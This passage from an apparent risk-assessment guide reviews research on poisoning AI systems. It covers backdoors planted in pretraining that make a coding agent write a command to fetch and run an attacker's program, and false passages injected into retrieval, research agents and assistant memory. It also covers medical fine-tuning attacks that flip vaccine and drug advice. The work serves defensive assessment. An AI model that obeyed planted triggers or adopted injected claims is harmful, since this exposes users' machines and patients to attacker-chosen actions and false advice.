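Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour in models of the Qwen3 design with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 percent was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands, using three further stages of training, all on clean data: fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practised tasks and received rewards for correct results.

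The poison linked a trigger to a command that would download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which a user might type in a normal request. The researchers trained three models for each combination, each from a different random start, and gave every test request 32 tries. The table shows the average result, with the lowest and highest of the three models in brackets.

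| Parameters | Trigger | At least one success in 32 tries | Success on a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | File path | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| 0.6 billion | File path | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
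| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |

The single-try figure fits a user who makes one request, while the 32-try figure fits an attacker who can wait for many users to encounter the trigger and needs only one success. An assessor can't reliably calculate one from the other. If every try were independent and every request equally vulnerable, a 1.8 percent chance on a single try would become about 44 percent over 32 tries. The measured figure was 10.5 percent, so the successes must have clustered on certain requests or in certain models.

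Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the model wrote out the command. They did not let the model attack a computer, although a second model judged that 98.5 percent of a sample of the file-path commands would have worked as written. Producing the command is therefore a demonstrated harm, while any damage to a user's machine is projected. Models trained without poison never produced the command. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks and the clean one scored 58.3 percent, so an ordinary capability test would not have revealed the backdoor.

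The style of the poisoned documents made a large difference. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the file path, the 32-try figure was 3.2 percent when the documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant, and 92.7 percent when they stated the same association in ordinary prose. So if a supplier tries one style of poison and it fails, that is little evidence that other styles would fail too.

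### Count or rate?

Hu and colleagues' poison made up 0.1 percent of a training set of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens spread over roughly 500,000 documents. That is about 240 times as much text as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The two results don't conflict, since they concern very different amounts of poison and very different behaviours.

Hu and colleagues' main results also don't show that an attacker needs to poison 0.1 percent of a larger data set, because they used the same 100 billion tokens for every model size. In a data set of fixed size, halving the number of poisoned documents also halves their share, so these results can't show whether the number or the share mattered. Souly and colleagues separated the two by keeping the number of poisoned documents constant while increasing the amount of clean text.

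Hu and colleagues ran some smaller tests in which each model had a training set suited to its size. With 250 poisoned documents, none of the five models they tried issued the command after post-training, even in 32 tries. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the smallest model issued the command within 32 tries 0.6 percent of the time, the middle one 20.8 percent and the largest 0.8 percent. Their poison rates were 0.07, 0.025 and 0.01 percent, respectively. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor the poison rate explains this order. These runs are too noisy to settle the question, because each figure comes from a single model, and the middle one issued the command more often than the average of three similar models that had seen ten times as many poisoned documents.

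The poisoned documents also differed in length, averaging about 200 tokens in Hu and colleagues' study and about 1,680 in Souly and colleagues'. The fairest match for Souly and colleagues' 250 documents is therefore Hu and colleagues' run with 2,500, which held about 500,000 tokens. In that run, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4 percent of requests, and in 0.07 percent of single tries. In Souly and colleagues' study, a similar amount of text reliably produced gibberish.

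Poison rate does matter when the attacker wants general degradation. The clinic's two false records moved its cut-off a long way because the clinic had only six genuine records. With 300 healthy and 300 ill patients and the same averages, the two false records would raise the cut-off only from 5.5 to about 5.52. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies general degradation in language models. It approximates the relative rise in perplexity on clean text as *C* × *r*ᵃ, where *r* is the poison rate, *C* is a constant and *a* determines how quickly the damage grows with *r*.

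They prove that *a* would normally be 2 if the training objective changed smoothly with the poison rate. A well-trained model is at the bottom of its error curve, where the curve is almost flat, so a small change to the model does very little damage. With *a* = 2, a tenth of the poison rate does a hundredth of the damage. In their trained models, however, *a* was not a whole number and varied with model size and training time. They suggest this is because rare examples carry much of the useful information in language. Whatever the exact value, the damage shrinks as the poison rate falls, so a large clean data set gives some protection against general degradation.

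A backdoor differs because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more clean text does little to contradict what the model learned from the poison. This is probably why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which would offset some of the dilution by clean text.

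### Why harmful behaviour can take more poison

A model is easy to teach to produce gibberish, since almost any sequence of wrong tokens will do. Teaching it to issue a working command is harder because it has to reproduce a fixed string exactly, in the right situation, and in a format it learns only after pretraining.

Later training also works against harmful behaviour. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but few have any reason to train them not to produce gibberish after an obscure phrase. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1 percent of a pretraining set. Souly and colleagues report that a gibberish backdoor in that experiment survived later training, while backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Researchers cannot measure compliance backdoors during pretraining, because a model that has not yet learned to refuse will continue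 a harmful text with or without the trigger. The number of poisoned documents needed for a harmful behaviour should therefore be the number that still works after safety training, which Souly and colleagues did not measure.

They tested whether later training could remove the German backdoor by fine-tuning the poisoned models on examples in which a user writes in German and the assistant answers in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 percent, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on Pythia. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, clean training barely affected the file-path backdoor. The 32-try figure for the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0 percent after fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning.

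The most likely explanation is that the German examples directly opposed the behaviour the researchers wanted to remove, while the clean agent training taught the model to use commands without contradicting the false association. If so, further training on clean data gives weak assurance unless the data covers the backdoored behaviour, and a developer who does not know about a backdoor will rarely have written examples against it.

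Evidence is mixed on whether larger models retain more of the effect of poisoning. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one company over a rival, then fine-tuned them on clean data, and found that larger models kept less of the effect. A model with 65 million parameters retained about 40 percent of it, and one with 709 million retained less than 15 percent. The behaviours and the training differed between the two experiments, so either trend may not hold for other systems.

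### Some targets are much easier than others

The amount of poison an attack needs also depends on which case the attacker wants to change. Xu and colleagues found a way to predict some of this variation without running an attack. They trained image classifiers on clean data many times from different random starts and recorded how often the classifiers labelled each picture correctly during training. When they poisoned 1 percent of the training data, attacks succeeded 47.28 percent of the time on the aeroplane pictures that the clean classifiers had labelled correctly most consistently, and 93.83 percent of the time on those they had labelled correctly least consistently.

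The gap can widen when the attacker has less poison. For pictures of dogs, a 1 percent poison rate gave success rates of 96.3 percent with consistent pictures and 98.8 percent with inconsistent ones. At a 0.1 percent poison rate, the success rates were 26.3 and 66.2 percent. An assessor who tested only at 1 percent would have concluded that the choice of picture hardly mattered.

These attacks were not backdoors, and the attacker knew the model's design and training data. The prediction method also failed on a second set of pictures, which had only 500 examples per class. Still, the clinic's case is similar, because readings just above its true cut-off are the easiest to change. An assessment should therefore report results for borderline cases separately, especially if wrong answers harm those patients most.

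### What these experiments leave open about frontier models

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with up to 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues tested models with up to 4 billion. Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, are much larger. Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable, because success rose with size across the range they tested. But they are extrapolating far beyond three sizes of one design, and Graf and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly cautions that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

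Graf and colleagues' 5.5 percent survival figure is for one open set of filters, and a frontier developer's private filters could let through more or less. Many developers also add a stage after general pretraining that gives more weight to high-quality text, and nobody has shown how this affects a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues studied. An assessor who relies on a supplier's frontier model can't settle these points from published experiments, and should use a wide range for the chance that an attack succeeds.

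Even an imperfect filter helps. If an attack needs 250 poisoned documents and a filter removes 99 percent of poisoned documents, the attacker has to get 25,000 into the unfiltered data. For a behaviour that needs 500,000 documents, an attacker posting in comment sections would have to try roughly 380 million pages at Graf and colleagues' survival rate. Writing that much text is relatively cheap, since Alber and colleagues spent less than $100 on 50,000 fake medical articles averaging 600 tokens each.

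### Questions for the assessor

For each model in the system, including any that came from a supplier, the assessor should be able to answer these questions:

- Which data shaped the model at each stage, and who could have changed that data before the developer took a copy?
- How many poisoned items, as a number and not only a share, could a named attacker get past the filters?
- What behaviour would the attacker want, and how much poison has anyone needed to produce something similar?
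- Did later training oppose that behaviour directly, or did it only teach other skills?
- Could an ordinary user supply the trigger by accident, and how many chances would the attacker have?
- Which cases would be easiest to change, and has anyone tested those separately?

If the supplier will not say what data it used, the assessor should record that as an unknown and not as a low risk.

A few hundred poisoned items can matter even among billions, and assuming otherwise is the usual mistake at this stage. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to their fine-tuning results on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. According to that formula, an attacker who wants a 50 percent success rate needs about 17 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 20 in a set of 100,000. Other formulas would fit the same results, so the exact numbers should be given little weight, but a hundredfold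 increase in the data made the attack only slightly harder. A larger web crawl may even help the attacker, because it takes in more pages where strangers can post.

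## Judging the deployment stage: ways in and what an attack needs

Deployment-time poisoning avoids most of the difficulties of attacking training data. The attacker doesn't have to get past a developer's filters or wait for a new model, and may need only one false passage instead of hundreds. But the system has to retrieve that passage when someone asks the relevant question, and the model has to base its answer on it. Published success rates depend heavily on how easy the researchers made these two steps.

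### Who can write to the sources

| Way in | Who can write to it | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document store | Staff, contractors, anyone using their accounts, and outsiders whose letters or forms the organisation files | At the next indexing, which may be minutes or weeks away |
| Open web pages | The site's owner, or whoever buys or breaks into the site | When the search engine next reads the page, or at once if the system fetches it directly |
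| User-written content | Almost anyone with an account, subject to moderators | As for other web pages, if the text survives moderation |
| An assistant's long-term memory | The user, the assistant itself, and outsiders whose links or documents the user opens | Usually in the next conversation |
| Data feeds and tool outputs | The supplier, and anyone whose text or activity passes through the feed | At the next call, often within seconds |

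An internal store can still contain text from strangers. A hospital's files include referral letters from elsewhere, and a shop's support records include customers' complaints. If software automatically adds this material to the searchable collection, the people who write it can use it to insert poisoned text.

*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual indexing process, in which software cleans each document, cuts it into chunks, converts the chunks into embeddings and stores them in a searchable database. A planted document has no effect until it has been indexed. Repairs are delayed too, because correcting a file does not correct the chunks already in the database. If the software rebuilds its index once a week, the system could keep using a false passage for up to a week after someone fixes the file.

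Search engines also take time to index changes to a web page, so moderators may delete a planted comment first. An assessor shouldn't count on that. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) mentions an editor of the Chinese-language Wikipedia whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went undiscovered for more than a decade.

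Data feeds and tool outputs are easy to overlook, because few people think of a price feed or a database query result as a document. A trading agent that reads news, for example, depends on a data feed. A false entry that the system stores and consults again is poisoning, while a single reading that someone alters just before a decision is closer to evasion.

### The two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), an early and much-cited study of these attacks, sets out two conditions for success. The retrieval condition is that the planted text is among the few passages the search returns. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer after reading that text.

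To find passages, the software converts the question into an embedding, compares it with the embedding of every chunk in the collection and returns the closest matches, often five. A planted text therefore competes mainly with other texts on the same subject, and adding a million documents about something else does little to keep it out.

Zou and colleagues' comparisons show why an attacker needs both conditions. They planted five texts for each question they used from Natural Questions, a standard test set. Texts that closely matched the question but made no false claim filled all five retrieved places, but produced the attacker's answer only 3 percent of the time. Texts that made the false claim without imitating the question filled about half the places and succeeded 69 percent of the time. Texts that did both filled 96 percent of the places and succeeded 97 percent of the time.

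To meet the generation condition, the planted text must outweigh the other passages and what the model learned in training. Training gives little protection on matters it could not have covered, such as a clinic's local rules or yesterday's news. Even on familiar matters, the operator usually wants the model to prefer the documents, since they may be more recent. An attacker can exploit this by planting text that claims the accepted answer has changed.

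### Five passages, one of them false

Suppose the clinic now uses an assistant that searches a collection of guidelines and papers. A nurse asks which reading of the blood marker calls for further tests, and the search returns five passages. One is a planted text that gives 6.9, and another is a genuine guideline that gives 5.5. The other three explain what the marker measures, how to take the sample and what the test costs. Only one of the five passages is false, but it is one of just two that answer the question, so a model with no basis for choosing between them would be wrong half the time.

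Zou and colleagues measured something similar. They varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted, using three sets of questions:

| Planted passages among the five | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44–54% |
| 2 | 64–76% |
| 3 | 78–84% |
| 4 | 88–93% |
| 5 | 99–100% |

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that attacks of this type work only when the planted passages outnumber the retrieved passages that contain the correct answer. A success rate near 50 percent with one false passage in five is compatible with this claim if, for many questions, few or none of the genuine passages contained the answer. An assessor should therefore count the retrieved passages that contain the correct answer, as well as the total.

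The table starts from passages that the search has already returned. If the search returns the planted text for 60 percent of the clinic nurses' questions, and the model adopts it in half of those cases, 30 percent of the answers are wrong. That figure is the "share corrupted" in the working formula. If two of the three irrelevant passages also gave 5.5, the planted text would be one of four passages that answer the question. If the model weighed all four equally, the share would fall to 15 percent. Real models do not weigh passages equally, so the clinic would have to test its own assistant to get a usable number.

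### What drives the published success rates

In more recent experiments, the attacker plants fewer texts or knows less about the question. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted a single document for each question. Zhang and colleagues altered one web page and tested a range of questions on the same topic.

| | Zou and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
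| Material searched | 2.7 to 8.8 million texts | 115 to 9,139 genuine passages, plus 100 planted ones | Google results |
| Planted | Five texts per question | One document per question | About 13 words on one page |
| Did the attacker know the question? | Yes, exactly | Yes, exactly | The topic, and most of the test questions |
| What counted as success | The reply contained the attacker's answer | A language model judged that the reply adopted it | The report named the attacker's invented product or service |
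| Attack success rate | 88–99% | 61–91% | 22–37% |

All of these wrong answers are demonstrated harm. Nobody acted on them.

The success rates of 61 to 91 percent in *ToxicRAG* need the most caution because the collections were so small. For Natural Questions, *ToxicRAG* mixed 100 planted documents with at most 127 genuine ones, although the full collection has 2.7 million. Planted documents were therefore easy to retrieve, and at least one appeared among the five retrieved passages for every question. In the largest of the three collections, with 9,139 genuine passages, this happened for only 66 percent of questions, and the attack succeeded on 61 to 63 percent. So the models nearly always accepted a planted document's claim once it was retrieved, and the attack's success depended mostly on retrieval.

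The results also varied between runs. One of the four models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, gave the attacker's answer to 88 percent of the Natural Questions items in the main experiment but 71 percent in a later one with nominally the same settings. That 17-point difference is larger than any of the attack's margins over its strongest rival, which ranged from 0 to 11 percentage points. A single language model both wrote the planted documents and graded the answers, although Lu and colleagues also checked its grading against three researchers' judgements.

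Grading replies by matching words can also overstate an attack's success. In *PoisonedRAG*, one reply said the attacker's answer was true only in an imaginary universe and then gave the correct answer, but word matching counted it as a successful attack. When people graded GPT-4's replies on Natural Questions, they put the success rate at 92 percent, compared with 97 percent from word matching.

Knowing the exact question helps an attacker, but the attack often works without it. When Zou and colleagues reworded the questions after planting the texts, the success rate fell from 91–99 percent to 79–93 percent. It fell further, to 52–72 percent, when they attacked an agent that chose its own search terms and could search several times. Collection size made little difference with five planted texts, and the attack still succeeded at least 94 percent of the time in a collection of 21 million Wikipedia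 passages. Lu and colleagues tested their single document in collections of up to 100,000, so no comparable result exists for it.

### Research agents and user-written pages

A research agent splits a question into many web searches and writes a report with sources. Zhang and colleagues found that these searches often led back to the same pages, so an attacker may not need to predict the searches. They asked three open agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics. Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages that the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, and more than half of those were on Reddit. For at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same user-written page for two or more questions. Two of the agents had 37 such pages in common, so a single edit could affect both.

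To avoid publishing false material, the researchers used software to alter search results before they reached the agent, rather than changing live web pages. When the agent retrieved the chosen page, the software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to the short excerpt in the search result. The success rate in the paper's abstract, 38 to 51 percent, counts only the runs in which the search returned the altered page. Across all runs, the rate was 22 to 37 percent with one altered page and 33 to 46 percent with three.

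Some choices in the experiment favoured the attacker. The researchers picked each page based on which ones the agents retrieved for the test questions, and the model that wrote the planted text was given 80 percent of the questions on its topic. The experiment also included no moderation. If moderators deleted half of such comments before a search engine read them, the rate would fall to between 11 and 18 percent. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer model might be harder to mislead. One choice made the attack harder, because the researchers always put their text last, where an agent is most likely to cut it off.

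The topic mattered as much as the agent. After reading the altered page, agents recommended an invented roadside-assistance service in 45 to 100 percent of runs, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30 percent. For weight-loss supplements, the agents never retrieved the chosen pages. In a separate test with 460 questions about supplements and similar substances, however, an invented compound appeared in 10 percent of the reports. An average across topics would therefore be a poor estimate for any particular system.

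Zhang and colleagues did not attack commercial agents, because that would have required publishing the false text, but they did check which sources two of these agents cited. User-written sites accounted for 12.1 percent of citations by Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4 percent of those by OpenAI's Deep Research. OpenAI's agent may have read more of these sites than it cited, but the gap suggests that developers' choices about sources can greatly change how exposed an agent is.

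### Memory adds a step

An attack through an assistant's memory has to succeed at three steps. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) separates writing, when the assistant saves the attacker's claim; retrieval, when it finds the claim again in a later session; and use, when the claim changes what it says or does. If writing succeeds 60 percent of the time, retrieval succeeds in 50 percent of those cases, and use succeeds in 70 percent of the cases that remain, the whole attack works 21 percent of the time. A paper that tested only the last step would report 70 percent. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns against confusing the success rate of a single step with that of the whole attack.

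The survey also describes an attack in which someone plants lasting records in an agent's memory just by asking it questions. This matters most where several people share one memory. The attack's inventors reported that they could plant a record more than 95 percent of the time and that the attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on most test sets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that these figures came largely from idealized or controlled settings. A supplier's claim that its assistant resists prompt injection does not show that the assistant's memory is protected, since *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against injection only partly cover memory. It also found that agents which save and retrieve more readily do better on long tasks but are easier to poison.

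Some companies already try to influence assistants in this way. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its security researchers had examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, that tried to make an assistant remember the company favourably, usually as a trusted source. The prompts were in links and buttons that offered to summarise a page. Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with the prompt already filled in. All the companies were real businesses, and tools for adding such buttons to a website are freely available.

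The report documents attempts but records no resulting harm. Microsoft gives no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many recommendations changed as a result. It used a fictional website to show that an assistant can save such an instruction, but it reports that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Its examples of damage, such as a firm that puts its reserves into cryptocurrency and fails, are projections.

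The count covers only links in email that Microsoft could examine, so it does not measure how common the practice is. The AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) refers to over 50 companies, but that figure appears to be the number of prompts, not companies.

### The two stages compared

| | Training-time poisoning | Deployment-time poisoning |
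|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way to add data before the developer takes a copy | A way to write to a source that the system consults |
| Cost | As little as $60 for a foothold in one web data set, but some behaviours may need hundreds of thousands of documents | Nothing for a comment or wiki edit, more for access to a private store |
| Delay before effect | Usually weeks or months, until someone trains and releases the model | Seconds for a feed, days or weeks for some indexes |
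| Reach | Every user of the model and of systems built on it, though a backdoor needs its trigger | People whose questions lead to the planted item; often one user in the case of memory |
| Persistence | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Until someone corrects the source and every stored copy |
| Reversibility | Difficult, since deleting the data leaves the model unchanged | Usually simple once someone finds the item |
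| Traceability | Poor, because one output rarely points to particular training data | Good if the system logs what it retrieved, otherwise poor |

Deployment-time poisoning can last a long time even when it is easy to reverse. The clinic could restore its guideline page in a minute, but the exposure window depends on how quickly somebody notices the change. An agent may also have saved a note from the false page, and *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* points out that an agent can reuse such a note after the original text has gone. If the agent summarised the claim in its own words, a search of its memory for the attacker's wording could find nothing.

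Logs help most when they record the passages used for each answer, with their dates. Some tracing tools can work directly from the retrieved passages. The tool in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for an answer that recurs across several documents, so it would work poorly if only one passage were planted.

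### When deployment data becomes training data

One false item can affect both stages, although the table treats them separately. A research agent may read a wiki page today, and a crawler may copy the same page into the training data for next year's model. Zou and colleagues argue that attacks on retrieval are feasible by citing the 2023 estimate, from research on training data, of how much of Wikipedia an attacker could manipulate. A propaganda operation such as the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, could reach chatbots through either training data or retrieval.

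An operator can also create the link by saving a system's answers and later training on them. In the clinic example, the altered page gave a cut-off of 6.9. Three patients with readings of 6 arrive while the page is wrong, and the program clears them all. The clinic saves each result as a new record labelled "healthy". Someone then restores the cut-off to 5.5, and the clinic believes the incident is over.

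Some months later, the clinic goes back to using a trained program and trains it on all its records. The healthy group now has values of 2, 3, 4, 6, 6 and 6, with a mean of 4.5. The ill group still has a mean of 8, so the new cut-off is 6.25, and the next patient with a reading of 6 goes home. Restoring the page did not correct the training records. The attacker never edited those records, so checking who had edited them would reveal no intruder.

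With a language model, false answers could accumulate quickly. An assistant that repeats one false answer ten times a day would put 90 examples into its logs in nine days, enough to plant Souly and colleagues' German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The comparison is rough, because correct answers from before the attack would contradict the false ones, while nothing in the clean data contradicted the backdoor. None of these experiments followed a planted passage into a retrained model, so this effect is a projection.

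An assessor should therefore ask whether anyone trains on the system's outputs, and whether the operator can tell which outputs relied on a source that later proved false. If the operator can tell, it can remove those outputs before the next training run. The clinic could also save a patient's record as "healthy" only after a later test confirms it, which would have kept out all three false labels.

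## Tracing harm in medicine

A false statement in a medical model's training data harms a patient only if the model repeats it, someone believes the output, and the patient's treatment changes for the worse as a result. Researchers have demonstrated the first step several times, with models that discourage vaccination or recommend dangerous drugs. None of those experiments tracked whether wrong answers affected patients, so an assessor has to estimate the later steps from other evidence.

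### From a wrong output to an injury

The clinic with the altered cut-off shows where the harm can stop:

| Step | In the clinic | What can stop the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | The program clears an ill patient with a reading of 6 | The attack fails, or no patient has a reading in the affected range |
| Reliance | The nurse accepts the result | The nurse knows the true cut-off, or the symptoms point the other way |
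| Changed treatment | The patient goes home without further tests | Clinic policy requires a second test, or a doctor orders one anyway |
| Injury | The untreated illness gets worse | The illness clears up, or the patient comes back in time |

People are more likely to catch a false alarm than a false all-clear, because a false alarm usually leads to more tests. These tend to expose the mistake, though they have their own costs and risks. A false all-clear ends the investigation, and the patient leaves before anyone has a reason to doubt the result. An assessor should therefore take the most care in checking outputs that lead staff to do nothing.

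Expert readers give only partial protection against a poisoned model. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers chose the right category for about 80 percent of the images when the suggestion was right, and for about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were about 82 and 46 percent. The experiment did not involve poisoning, but a radiologist cannot tell from a wrong suggestion whether an attacker caused it.

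Discovering a harm can take a very long time, and it comes too late for patients who are already injured, but it can protect others from exposure. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded harm that involved no attacker. For decades, a standard estimate of kidney function included an adjustment for race, which delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation until its removal in 2022. The formula was public throughout, but clinicians accepted it as normal practice. They might also accept a poisoned model's errors if those errors follow a familiar pattern.

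### Alber and colleagues' poisoned models

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper that inventoried The Pile, is the best-known demonstration of poisoning at the training stage. Alber and colleagues chose ten topics in each of three fields (general medicine, neurosurgery and medications) and had GPT-3.5 write 5,000 fake articles on each topic. They left other topics unpoisoned for comparison. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they produced all 150,000 articles within 24 hours.

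They then trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, each on 31.4 billion tokens. One was trained on clean data, and the other six each had data poisoned in one of the three fields, at a rate of either 0.5 or 1 percent. They also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens.

Those poison rates are high. At 0.5 percent, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 157 million poisoned tokens. The fake articles for one field contained only about 30 million tokens, so the model must have trained on each article about five times, or about ten times at the 1 percent rate. Alber and colleagues put the articles directly into the training batches, so their experiment measures the effect of poison already in the training data, not how much an outsider could get past a developer's filters.

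To measure harm, the researchers gave each model the beginning of a sentence about some aspect of a medical topic, such as treatment or risks, and let the model continue. People then reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages. The poisoned models produced harmful text more often than the clean one.

Alber and colleagues got a more striking result from a smaller attack on a single subject, vaccines. They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with misinformation from 2,000 fake articles, and harmful content rose by 4.8 percent. Kowatek's news story *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI* puts the cost of the articles at $5, consistent with the price of the larger batch.

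These results demonstrate harm only at the first step in the table. The models were small, and in the main tests they only continued a text, with no training in answering questions and no medical sources to consult. Nobody would offer such a model to patients. Alber and colleagues also tried to repair a poisoned model with better prompts, retrieved medical material and fine-tuning on medical questions and answers, but none of the three fixed the harmful output. A clinical product built on a poisoned base model could therefore keep the false claims, although a commercial developer's later training would be much more extensive than these repairs.

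### Is the 4.8 percent relative or absolute?

A rise of 4.8 percent could mean 4.8 percentage points, which would be about five more harmful passages in every hundred. It could also mean that the harmful share became 1.048 times as large, which would hardly matter. Journalists repeat the number without explaining which meaning is correct.

Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that over 7 percent of the answers were harmful at the 0.001 percent poison rate. If the rise was in percentage points, the clean model's share of harmful answers was a little over 2 percent. If the rise was relative, the clean model's share was about 6.7 percent, and the poison added only about 0.3 percentage points.

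The rise that Alber and colleagues reported was almost certainly in percentage points, because they reviewed only hundreds of passages by hand. Distinguishing 2.2 from 7.0 percent with ordinary statistical confidence takes about 150 passages from each model, while detecting a relative rise, from 6.7 to 7.0 percent, would have taken roughly 50,000. This conclusion is an inference, since the 7 percent figure comes from a secondhand account.

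Even as an absolute figure, the 4.8 points should not go directly into a risk estimate. Several of the sentence openings in the vaccine test were about dangers, risks or side effects, which makes any model more likely to produce alarming text. The effect might be smaller for people who ask a chatbot when to book a child's vaccination.

The cost of attacking a larger model depends on whether the number of poisoned articles has to grow with the training data. Kowatek quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would need 40,000 articles and cost under $100. That is 20 times the 2,000 articles in the original attack, so the estimate assumes that the poisoned share has to stay the same. If the fixed count that Souly and colleagues found for backdoors applied here, 2,000 articles would still be enough. A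 constant share is the more plausible assumption, because the vaccine attack had no trigger and the accurate text about vaccines in a larger crawl would contradict it. Under either assumption, the cost is too low to deter an attacker.

The poisoned models matched the clean ones on the usual benchmarks, including medical exam questions. This is limited evidence that the poisoning is hard to detect, because the exams cover all of medicine and the poison concerned only a few topics. Models this small also tend to do little better than guessing on such exams, so their scores may have had little room to fall.

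### Fine-tuning on bad advice

A later experiment used models much closer to those a hospital might deploy. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, took 1,200 discharge notes from a public database of anonymised intensive-care records. They used GPT-4 to summarise each note and write one proper and one harmful answer for each of three tasks: whether to recommend a Covid-19 vaccine, which tests to order and which drugs to prescribe. They fine-tuned several models on 1,000 notes and tested them on the remaining 200. The table shows the share of test patients for whom two of the models made each recommendation.

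| Recommendation | GPT-4o, clean | GPT-4o, poisoned | Llama 3.3 70B, clean | Llama 3.3 70B, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| A dangerous pair of drugs | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

These shifts are far larger than those in Alber and colleagues' models, but the attacker had far more control. Yang, Jin and colleagues found that the attack succeeded more often as the poisoned share of the fine-tuning set grew. For CT scans and X-rays, the success rate levelled off only when that share reached around 75 percent. The 50 to 90 examples that planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo would not have been enough for this attack.

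The likely reason is again the missing trigger. In a mixed set, some patients' notes come with advice to vaccinate and similar notes come with advice against it, so the model learns from both and tends to give the more common advice. Yang, Jin and colleagues have in mind an attacker who fine-tunes a medical model and offers it for download. That attacker could expect results like those in the table, but a contractor who slipped 50 bad answers into a hospital's own set of 1,000 could not.

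Yang, Jin and colleagues' benchmark results are more informative than Alber and colleagues', because GPT-4o scored high enough for a decline to show. The model poisoned on the testing task scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart on all three medical benchmarks. The model poisoned against vaccination fell from 73.6 to 69.9 percent on one of them, and the model poisoned on drugs fell from 67.7 to 61.2 percent on another. Yang, Jin and colleagues treat the differences as negligible, but both of these falls are more than three times the standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. Someone with a clean copy for comparison might have noticed them, but a hospital that downloads a finished model has no such copy, and a score of 70 percent looks normal.

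The advice itself would not have revealed the attack either. Before any poisoning, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every test patient, while Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters recommended it for only 8 percent. A poisoned GPT-4o recommended it for 20 percent, so it would look more favourable to vaccination than an unpoisoned Llama 2. The models also gave reasons for not recommending the vaccine, such as a patient's chronic illness or weakened immune system, which are sometimes good reasons.

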